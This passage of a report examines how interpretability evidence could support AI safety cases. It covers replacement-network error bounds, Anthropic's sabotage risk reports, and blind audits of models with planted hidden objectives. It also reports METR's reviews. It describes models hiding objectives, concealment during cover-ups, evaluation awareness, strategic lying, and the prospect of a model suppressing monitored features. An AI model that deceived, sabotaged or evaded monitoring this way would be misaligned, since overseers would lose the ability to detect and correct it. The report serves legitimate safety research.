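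The completeness score covers a single prompt, so it does not show whether the omitted parts could change the output on other inputs, which is what an assessor means by completeness. A graph can also miss the most important step. When asked to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked option B, and the graph traced this to a feature that is active on the correct option. The graph does not explain how the model identified that option, because this depends on attention, which the method holds fixed. The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when the answer depended on their being suppressed.

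In another example, a user requested malware in garbled spelling and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They were not surprised, because the prompt was unlike the transcoder's training text. But attackers can write such prompts, so an explanation may fail on the inputs that matter most to a safety claim.

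Causal tests moderately supported the graphs. Over 20 prompts, the influence a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the model and the corrected network in the same way, their responses were similar one layer later but diverged over subsequent layers.

### Paraphrases that change the features

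Ladner and Althoff tested whether features persist when the wording changes. They studied replacement networks for five small open models: OpenAI's GPT-2, Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.2, and DeepSeek's retrained version of Qwen. In each test sentence, they chose a target word with many meanings and changed the text before it. A minor paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, and a medium one replaced every content word. For a major paraphrase, a language model rephrased the sentence.

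They then measured the overlap between the lists of the 20 most active features before and after the change, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. If 15 of the 20 remain, the two lists together contain 25 different features, so the overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. The table shows the lowest overlap they could find for each sentence, averaged over the model's layers.

| Model and replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
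|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Qwen, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

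At GPT-2's worst layer, the autoencoder's overlap was 0.27 for minor paraphrases and 0.05 for major ones, which means that only about two of the 20 features remained after a major paraphrase.

Ladner and Althoff found these overlaps by recording the model's activity for each paraphrase, drawing the smallest box around the recordings, and searching the box for the point with the least overlap. Like the boxes extracted from the F-15's networks, this box includes combinations that never occurred, so there may be no sentence that produces the point they found.

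Their most striking example has the same problem. It is a request to describe how "someone could culture a sample" with equipment bought online, for which four of Gemma 2's eight most active features concerned biology. Ladner and Althoff allowed harmless changes such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", and their search found a point in the resulting box where all four features had dropped out of the top eight. A reviewer who relied on features would then have missed the subject of the request. But Ladner and Althoff do not show that an actual rewording of the request has this effect.

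Some changes in the features are also legitimate. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21% of the minor paraphrases, so a faithful account of its activity should change too. A replacement network whose features never changed would have perfect overlap but be useless. Ladner and Althoff therefore measured the replacement network's error separately.

### Proving a limit on the error

They call a replacement network δ-equivalent to the model at a given layer if its error is never more than δ anywhere in a declared set H of possible activity:

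- **Sparse autoencoder:** max |h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ for every h in H
- **Transcoder:** max |MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ for every h in H

SAE and TC stand for the two replacement networks, and MLP stands for the block of neurons that the transcoder imitates. The maximum is over the individual numbers in the list, so δ limits the error in each one. Hadad and colleagues proved a guarantee of the same form for circuits in image networks. Ladner and Althoff apply it to language by using the box around a sentence's paraphrases as H.

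They prove a bound with reachability analysis, which calculates a set certain to contain every output a network can produce from a given set of inputs. The calculation is easy for steps that only multiply and add. For other functions, the analysis substitutes a straight line plus a range that covers the difference between the line and the function.

Suppose a block computes ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and its transcoder computes 0.5x + 0.2. Over this interval, ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. Subtracting the transcoder's output cancels the 0.5x, so the error lies between −0.2 and 0.3, which proves δ = 0.3. Bounding the two outputs separately gives ranges of 0 to 1 and −0.3 to 0.7, and the smallest δ provable from those ranges alone is 1.3.

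The verifier tries different values of δ to find the smallest it can prove, and a separate search looks for the largest error in the box. The true worst error lies between the two results. Checking one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

For GPT-2's autoencoder, the certified bound at layer 1 was below 1, similar to the amount by which paraphrasing changed the model's own activity. Both the bound and the errors found by searching rose in later layers, so the trend is not just a result of conservative proofs. Autoencoders for the other models followed the same pattern. Transcoders generally had larger errors, as expected, since they must approximate a computation.

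### Training for a smaller bound

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder to minimise both its error on the original sentence and the size of its possible errors over the whole box. This reduced the certified bound by about 90%. The average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, which makes the features easier to review but may leave some hazards without a corresponding feature. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that even a faithful replacement network can be incomplete.

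The bounds remained large despite the 90% reduction. After retraining, the median bound was about 50, although the median box extended only 0.7 on either side of its centre. The proof therefore allows an error about 70 times as large as the variation from paraphrasing. For a quarter of the sentences, the bound exceeded 870. When Ladner and Althoff used boxes extending only 0.01 each way, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30, probably because it had made the autoencoder less accurate on ordinary sentences. An assessor would also need to know how errors of this size affect later layers, which δ does not measure.

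The same calculations can prove that some features remain among the top 20. A feature is certain to stay there if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible activity. Only two or three of the original 20 passed this test after retraining. Because the retrained autoencoder was much closer to the model, Ladner and Althoff attribute the instability to GPT-2 itself. They may be right, but that would not make a safety claim based on those features more secure.

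Each certificate also covers only one layer. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's box from recorded activity, without calculating everything the earlier layers could produce from the permitted paraphrases. A proof for the whole model would have to show that each layer's possible outputs fit inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for that, and enlarging them would weaken the bounds.

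### Reading neurons directly

If a model's own neurons were readable, there would be no replacement error to bound. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of them are. Cammarata helped find some of the early evidence for superposition but now believes that researchers misread it. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". Preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Jobs that look unrelated often developed from one another. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

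Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

Later experiments give firmer evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in part of a Qwen model to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A second model, given a written description of a neuron, could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. Passages on closely related subjects would have made a harder test. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that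 really have several meanings.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automatically generated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. In *Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. Neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than keyword searches, but not better than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

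Researchers disagree about whether neurons are as useful as learned features. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that transcoders were clearly better than neurons on all their measures. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons were as sparse as autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. Using neurons takes less compute because it doesn't require training a replacement network. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with nine billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on one high-end AI chip.

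The amount of material to review is still a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed, which a reviewer's work depends on, rose about twentyfold.

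Neurons are useful to an assessor because an ablation acts directly on the part named in the explanation. But their labels are still approximate, and attention heads need a separate explanation. If 2–4% of the poles in a model with a million neurons remained unexplained, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles, any of which might matter to a safety claim.

### Training models with sparse weights

A developer could also design the model to be readable, as the York group did with SCANN. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. On a set of simple tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. One circuit closed quotations in computer code with the right kind of mark. It used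 one neuron to detect quotation marks, another to distinguish single from double, and an attention head to carry that information to the end of the quotation.

These models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They were still hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and frontier models are far larger. Gao and colleagues also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one to explain it. A sparse model used that way is another surrogate, so an assessor would again need a limit on its error.

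Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down completely into readable parts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within about 18 months. Anthropic already uses evidence from features in its release decisions, without a complete account of the model.

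## Interpretability evidence in Anthropic's risk assessments

In November 2024, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, the company's first detailed description of how evidence about a model's internals might support a safety case. ASL-4 was Anthropic's label for powerful near-future models that might be capable of sabotage, such as secretly undermining the company's safety research. One sketch relied on interpretability, another on limiting the harm a model could do, and the third on studying what its training rewarded. Grosse presented all three as hypothetical and acknowledged that none fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

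### A safety case built on features

The interpretability sketch claims that a model could not sabotage the organisation or undermine its oversight without activating features that the company monitors. Features here are the units of a sparse autoencoder or a similar replacement network. The company would:

1. Look for features linked to sabotage, for example by checking which ones become active when researchers instruct the model to misbehave or disturb its activity so that it does.
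2. Sort them into two groups. Features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active in ordinary use. Features of medium concern, such as deception, are harmless in some contexts, including role play.
3. Monitor these features while people use the model, and analyse in detail any session that sets off the monitoring.
4. Withdraw the model and return to a weaker one if high-concern features are active more than a handful of times.
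5. Test the method on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

In one kind of test, researchers ablate a feature in a model organism and see whether the sabotage stops. This can show that the feature is necessary for sabotage in that model, but the safety claim requires it to be necessary in the deployed model. Suppose 20 model organisms all need the same feature to sabotage. If they were a random sample of all the ways a model could go wrong, an assessor could be 95% confident that at most 14% of those ways don't need the feature. But researchers built all 20, probably by similar methods, so they are not a random sample. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports a related problem in GPT-2, where backup heads performed a task after researchers removed the heads that normally performed it.

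The sketch also assumes, and would need to support, that training did not reward the model for suppressing the monitored features and that the model cannot suppress them by itself. Grosse considered that ability implausible for the models in question but noted that a real safety case would have to justify that judgment.

### Finding features that should almost never be active

The interpretability researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill objected to the first step. A sparse autoencoder generally learns features that are active somewhere in its training data, but a high-concern feature should rarely be active in a safe model. Researchers would therefore have to look for it outside ordinary use.

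Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways to find the features that are active when a model misbehaves. Researchers could learn them from an earlier version of the model, before safety training, or record the model's activity as it reads transcripts, written by others, of harmful behaviour. They could also tell the model to misbehave, but a safe model should refuse to do anything catastrophic even when told to. Disturbing the model's activity might work, but the resulting features might not describe the undisturbed model. Each method assumes that a feature found in one setting will also be active when the deployed model misbehaves on its own. Researchers could gather enough evidence to think this likely, but hardly enough to be very confident.

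Features of medium concern should be easier to find. A model lies harmlessly when it role-plays a dishonest car salesman or bluffs in a party game, so researchers could learn a deception feature from those cases. They would then test whether the feature is also active when a model assures a user that sabotaged code is safe.

Grosse agreed that finding high-concern features was an open problem. One possible solution is to look for a combination of features, such as an active feature for harmful intent with inactive features for fiction. Circuits could also replace single features, though an assessor would then have to deal with disagreements between circuit analyses.

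Later evidence suggests that even medium-concern features are difficult to identify. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes a game that led 38 models to lie strategically. Features whose automatic labels mentioned deception failed tests of activation and steering (changing a feature's activity to alter what the model does). In a separate insider-trading scenario, the overall pattern of unlabelled features helped distinguish compliant answers from deceptive ones. A developer might therefore have a useful detector without being able to explain what it detects, and would have to support it with error rates.

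*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes Grosse's approach as promising for detecting deception before deployment, but notes that researchers have trouble confirming that learned features capture every worrying pattern of reasoning.

### Blind audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can measure the value of internal access by planting a fault and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model:

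| Teams | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Model weights and training data | Yes, all three |
| One | Conversation with the model only | No |

This is encouraging, but the three successful teams could both examine the weights and search the training data for documents about reward models. The fourth team could do neither, so the result does not show how much interpretability contributed. Because only one team lacked this access, chance could also explain part of the difference.

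Anthropic later automated the investigation. Its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a language model that investigates other models, using tools that include a view of their active features. The investigating model found the same hidden objective in 13% of runs, and in 42% when another program combined the findings of many runs. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. If an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has one, and an audit would find it 42% of the time and never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 3%.

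*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test, with 56 models that each have a planted behaviour and do not admit to it when asked. An automated investigator audited the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model and read the replies. Some tools that worked well alone did not improve the investigation, apparently because the investigator made poor use of their output. Human experts might use them better, as the teams in the first audit may have done.

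Anthropic also reported in January 2026 that its pre-deployment audit could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. This is a useful minimum standard, but a safety case would have to address the harder problem of a model that hides its sabotage.

In all these tests, researchers planted the faults through further training. Planted faults may leave clearer traces than faults that develop gradually during training, but nobody can check this without a confirmed example of a fault that developed gradually. The tests measure how well an audit finds known types of fault, which is useful supporting evidence but does not give the detection rate for a new frontier model.

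### The pilot risk report

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, its first full assessment of the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) focused on Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think these two general points were enough on their own, so they also assessed individual routes to harm.

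Unlike Grosse's sketch, the argument does not depend on a list of features that must be active before sabotage can happen. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the work, explains that the team had previously written detailed safety cases for hypothetical models. With a real model, the team had to establish what security it had in place and what interpretability evidence it could obtain soon, which changed its focus considerably.

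METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the pilot report with access to nonpublic evidence. METR (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

### Inside Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026, Anthropic was studying the internals of its models much more extensively. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it released only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, spends about 32 of its 245 pages on "white-box" analyses of internal activity. They cover four subjects:

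| Subject | What the researchers analysed |
|---|---|
| Training | Internal activity on a large number of training transcripts |
| Overly aggressive actions | Representations behind destructive actions, and how later training affected them |
| Covering up wrongdoing | One case involving a way around permissions and another involving access to the correct answer |
| Awareness of tests and graders | Awareness that the model did not express in words, and the effect of inhibiting it |

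Analyses of cover-ups involving earlier versions of the model showed that features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active even where the written reasoning left the model's intentions unclear. This activity makes an innocent mistake less likely, but, as Templeton and colleagues warned about features for lying, it does not prove an intention to deceive.

Internal evidence is particularly useful when a model's written reasoning may be unreliable. Mythos Preview wrote its reasoning in a scratchpad, which Anthropic tried not to reward or punish during training. But Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that a technical error let the reward depend on the scratchpad in 8% of training episodes. Such training can teach a model to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Researchers can analyze the model's internal activity without trusting the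 scratchpad, although the same training could also have changed the features they examine.

The update, published with the system card, assesses the risk of harmful actions the model might take on its own initiative. It concludes that this risk was very low but higher than for earlier models, partly because the model could do more damage when it misbehaved. Anthropic compares the model to an expert mountain guide who takes clients on more dangerous climbs.

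Interpretability has a modest role in this conclusion. In the update, Anthropic bases its judgment of the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches its developers' intentions) mainly on an alignment audit, monitored internal use, checks on the training data and environments, experience with earlier models, and tests of the model's ability to act covertly. Interpretability contributes to the audit but is not listed separately. When discussing earlier models, Anthropic says it is "further reassured" by white-box work but describes the amount of that work as limited.

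In the update, Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which misaligned computation influences most of what a model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which occurs only in particular situations. It suggests measuring coherence as the share of possible inputs that trigger misaligned computation, as judged with perfect interpretability. A stronger method would provide this measurement, which nobody can make today. Anthropic considers its audit better at finding coherent misalignment and relies more on internal use and monitoring to find the context-dependent kind, since an auditor may never try the few inputs that trigger it.

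### What the steering tests added

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's researchers investigated this by finding internal representations related to evaluation awareness and inhibiting them. A simple way to inhibit a representation is to subtract its direction from the model's activity:

new activity = h − αd

where h is the list of numbers for a token, d is the direction and α sets the strength. The researchers then repeated the behavioural tests. If the model behaves well only because it recognises a test, inhibiting that recognition should make its behaviour worse.

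The effect depended on the behaviour. Mythos Preview became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions from application developers and to assist with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Earlier models had shown a similar pattern. Ordinary tests had therefore probably somewhat overstated Mythos Preview's safety against misuse. This is the kind of counter-evidence the Ministry of Defence expects developers to look for.

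The small change in deception is harder to interpret. The model may have behaved the same whether or not it recognised a test, or the researchers may have missed some of the representations that carry this recognition or inhibited them too weakly. Repeating the procedure on a model organism that behaves well only during tests would help distinguish these explanations, since a working method should expose its bad behaviour. Inhibiting random directions at the same strength would show whether misuse increased because the model lost awareness of the test or because the intervention disrupted it more generally.

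Anthropic gives monitored internal use more weight than steering because staff were using the model for real work, so there was no test to recognise. But real work is less varied and less adversarial than an audit, and may not trigger rare behaviour. For more extreme situations, Anthropic treats the steering results as "some evidence" against misbehaviour that appears only when the model believes its situation is real. Based on internal use and steering together, it judges that there is a low risk that evaluation awareness has misled the assessment.

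### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, presents a more formal argument about misalignment, with eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and it has four supports:

| Source of evidence | Anthropic's judgment of such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to cause misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
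| The training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

None of the eight claims is specifically about what happens inside the models. In the Mythos Preview documents, white-box analyses were part of the alignment assessment, so such evidence bears most directly on the fourth support. If it proved unreliable, the assessment would be weaker, but the other three supports would remain. This is a reasonable way to use an immature method, and it means Anthropic is not asking a reviewer to accept a mechanistic explanation as proof that the models are safe.

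The four supports are less independent than they appear in the table. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if earlier assessments would have detected a problem, and those assessments used many of the same methods. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

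### METR's reviews

METR's reviews show how well these arguments persuaded an outside assessor. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the case for Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and rated the four general claims behind that conclusion separately:

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour of the argument | METR's view |
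|---|---|---|
| Models trained this way are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harmful actions very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |

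The second and third claims matter most for interpretability. An assessor can readily accept that Anthropic looked for dangerous goals and found none, but it is much harder to show that the search would have succeeded if the model had been hiding them. METR did not accept the third claim, which Anthropic had supported partly with "exploratory" interpretability work. METR expected models to recognise artificial test scenarios and wanted a deeper study of how this affected their behaviour. It also pointed to clearly misaligned actions that the alignment assessment had not caught, which suggested there might be others.

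METR added that it was more confident in the overall conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Service experience is legitimate evidence, but it comes too late to help decide whether to release a model.

METR was more critical in October, when it reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the models in use in July posed low risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

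Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not rerun the white-box analyses, so their review does not show what interpretability could establish. But if the models' limited abilities are the main reassurance, the safety argument will weaken as the models improve. Evidence about their goals, including evidence from their internals, would have to support much more of the conclusion.

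METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about evidence on other risks. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI systems that automate research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

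### What embedded assessors may see and publish

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give outside evaluators closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence is too sensitive to publish because it would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets. Instead, selected outsiders would examine it and publish reasoned conclusions. The company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and wanted evaluators to be experts who hold no shares in the companies they assess.

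EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company cannot veto their reports. By contrast, Anthropic had the right to block the October review entirely, although it did not block or redact any of it.

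The first results of this arrangement appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive private information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

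Embedded assessors can therefore base their judgments on much better evidence, but the public has to take more of it on trust. A company may want to keep private the same details that determine whether an interpretability result is convincing, such as the inputs, the ablation method and the failed attempts. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A second assessor with the same access could repeat a white-box analysis, but readers of a redacted report could not.

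OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so it should be able to challenge claims about a model's internals. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

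### Why a risk report is not certification

Bowman and colleagues called their document a risk report instead of a safety case because a safety case would imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level set in advance, whereas they had only estimated it. A reader can agree with their estimate and still think the risk is too high.

Certification also requires someone outside the company to decide whether a system may be used. METR can dispute Anthropic's reasoning in public, which may well influence the company, but it does not make that decision. When METR was uncertain about the third claim for Opus 4.6, the model was already in public use. An aviation regulator with similar doubts about an engine controller could withhold approval until the manufacturer supplied better evidence.

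Anthropic's risk assessments also differ in timing from safety cases in established industries, which Feakins and colleagues describe as arguments that cover a system from development until after deployment. The pilot report described risk in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic published it at the end of October. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use, which began on 24 February 2026. It published the full risk assessment six weeks later.

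## What an assessor would need to be shown

An assessor with the power to refuse approval should be able to tell a developer what evidence would be enough. For a mechanistic explanation, that depends on what the developer claims. The seven cases bear on three kinds of claim: that a network has a particular fault, that it lacks a particular mechanism, and that its failures stay below a stated limit.

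### Three kinds of claim

An investigator can show that a fault exists with a single input on which the network goes wrong. Anyone can confirm the fault by running the network, so the explanation that led to the input can be incomplete or mistaken. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to find sentences that GPT-2 often got wrong, without fully understanding how the model processed them. Anthropic's steering tests similarly suggested that ordinary tests had overstated a model's safety against misuse. The KBANN rules were less useful for finding faults because they corrected most of the network's mistakes on promoters instead of reproducing them.

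To show that a mechanism is absent, a developer has to rule it out everywhere. If an explanation accounts for 80% of a network's behaviour and contains nothing dangerous, a dangerous mechanism could still be in the other 20%. The explanation doesn't make absence 80% likely, either. A mechanism that is active on one input in a million contributes almost nothing to an average, so an explanation can easily omit it and still score well. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that components outside it may handle unusual cases.

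Failing to find the mechanism is weak evidence that it is absent unless the search is very good. If a search never raises false alarms and finds the mechanism with probability d when it is present, a clean result multiplies the odds that it is present by 1 − d. Reducing the probability from 5% to 0.1% would require a d of about 98%. Anthropic's automated auditors found a planted objective 42% of the time at best.

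An incomplete explanation can still support a claim that something is absent if there is a proven bound on the effect of the unexplained part. Compact proofs set this bound by assuming the worst about everything the explanation omits. SCANN has no unexplained part, because its rules are the numbers it calculates with. Replacement networks for language models do leave a part unexplained, and nobody has bounded its effect on the model's final output.

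A developer can show that failures stay below a limit without identifying causes. An explanation that is wrong about the mechanism can support this claim as long as its outputs stay close enough to the network's.

| Claim | Fidelity | Faithfulness | Completeness | Best case so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault exists | Not needed once the network itself shows the fault | Needed only to say what causes the fault | Not needed | GPT-2's errors when both names occur twice |
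| A mechanism is absent | Not enough, even at 100% on a sample | Needed for every part that could contain the mechanism | Needed on all declared inputs, or a proven limit on the remainder | SCANN, by design |
| Failures stay below a limit | Needed, as a measured rate or a proven maximum difference | Not needed | Needed only as a limit on the effect of whatever is missing | Compact proofs for finding the largest of four numbers |

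### From a safe surrogate to a safe network

If reviewers read a surrogate's rules and show that they are safe, they still have to show that this result holds for the network, either by measuring how often the surrogate and the network disagree or by bounding how far apart their outputs can be.

The counting argument is statistical. Whenever the network produces a hazardous output, there are two possibilities. Either the surrogate gives the same output, which is then hazardous too, or the two disagree. For inputs drawn from one distribution, it follows that

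P(network hazardous) ≤ P(surrogate hazardous) + P(disagreement)

If the surrogate is perfectly safe, the first term on the right is zero and the limit is 1 minus the fidelity. The F-15 researchers' rules had 82% fidelity on the Iris flowers, so the limit would be 18% if those rules were perfectly safe. That fidelity was estimated from only 150 flowers, so an assessor who wanted 95% confidence would have to use a limit of about 24%.

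This calculation treats every disagreement as dangerous, which is usually pessimistic but can be correct. For example, if the seven-input unit from the discussion of KBANN controls a valve that a single large input must never open, then all three disagreements between the unit and its short rule are hazards.

The statistical argument also adds little when a program can recognise hazardous outputs, because the developer can run that program on the network's outputs directly. If the surrogate is safe, every hazardous output in the sample is also a disagreement between the network and the surrogate, but some disagreements are harmless, so direct testing limits the hazard rate at least as tightly. The surrogate helps when people have to judge what is hazardous. Experts can then review its short set of rules once, and a computer can compare its outputs with the network's on millions of unlabelled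 inputs.

The other argument is uniform, meaning that it covers every declared input. Write N for the network, E for the surrogate and h for the output above which there is a hazard. Suppose N(x) and E(x) never differ by more than δ, and E(x) never rises above h − m, where m is the surrogate's margin. Then

N(x) ≤ E(x) + δ ≤ h − m + δ

which is below h whenever m is greater than δ. As an example, let guide-vane angles above 25 degrees be hazardous and let the surrogate's rules never exceed 22. The margin is 3 degrees. If the network never differs from the rules by more than 2 degrees, it stays at or below 24 and is safe. If the difference could reach 4 degrees, the network might still be safe, but the argument would not show it.

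The margin must be larger when the network chooses among several options. The network may score the surrogate's top option up to δ lower than the surrogate does, and another option up to δ higher, so the surrogate's top option must lead by more than 2δ to guarantee that the network makes the same choice.

The uniform argument doesn't use probabilities, so it holds for rare inputs and for inputs that an attacker picks. Wu and colleagues' proofs for networks that combine permutations have this form. Ladner and Althoff provide the δ for language models, though only for one layer at a time. They call a replacement network faithful if δ is "sufficiently small" but give no figure. For the uniform argument to work, δ must be smaller than the margin. But the smallest δ they can prove for a middle layer of GPT-2 is large, and nobody has worked out how far the layer's activity must stay from a hazard.

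### What a sample can establish

If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that gives this result at least a 5% chance is about 3/n. A developer who sees no disagreement in 3,000 trials can say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A single disagreement raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The trials have to be independent, so a thousand consecutive frames from one video do not count as a thousand trials.

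The safety standard IEC 61508 sets limits on failure rates for systems that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. According to the software company itemis's glossary, the weakest of the standard's four assurance levels allows between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100, and the strictest allows between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. A limit of 18% is too high for even the weakest level. To come within the strictest, a safe surrogate would have to match the network on every one of more than 30,000 independent trials, which a computer could run quickly.

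Systems that operate continuously are much harder to assess. For them, the strictest level allows between one failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion. Showing that a system meets even the easier end of that range would take 300 million hours of operation without a disagreement, or about 34,000 years.

These comparisons are only a yardstick because, as itemis explains, the figures apply to random hardware failures and not to software faults. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard is ambivalent on this, since one part highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at the strictest level, while another acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A failure rate does make sense for a fixed network because, although the network may give the same wrong answer every time it receives a certain input, nobody can predict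 when that input will arrive.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why testing alone cannot close the gap. For an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program, the chance that it runs for a further time t, after running for t₀ without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An even chance of surviving another billion hours therefore requires a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but only if it is very strong. In one of their examples, an assessor who tests for a thousand hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours must essentially have believed the claim before the test began.

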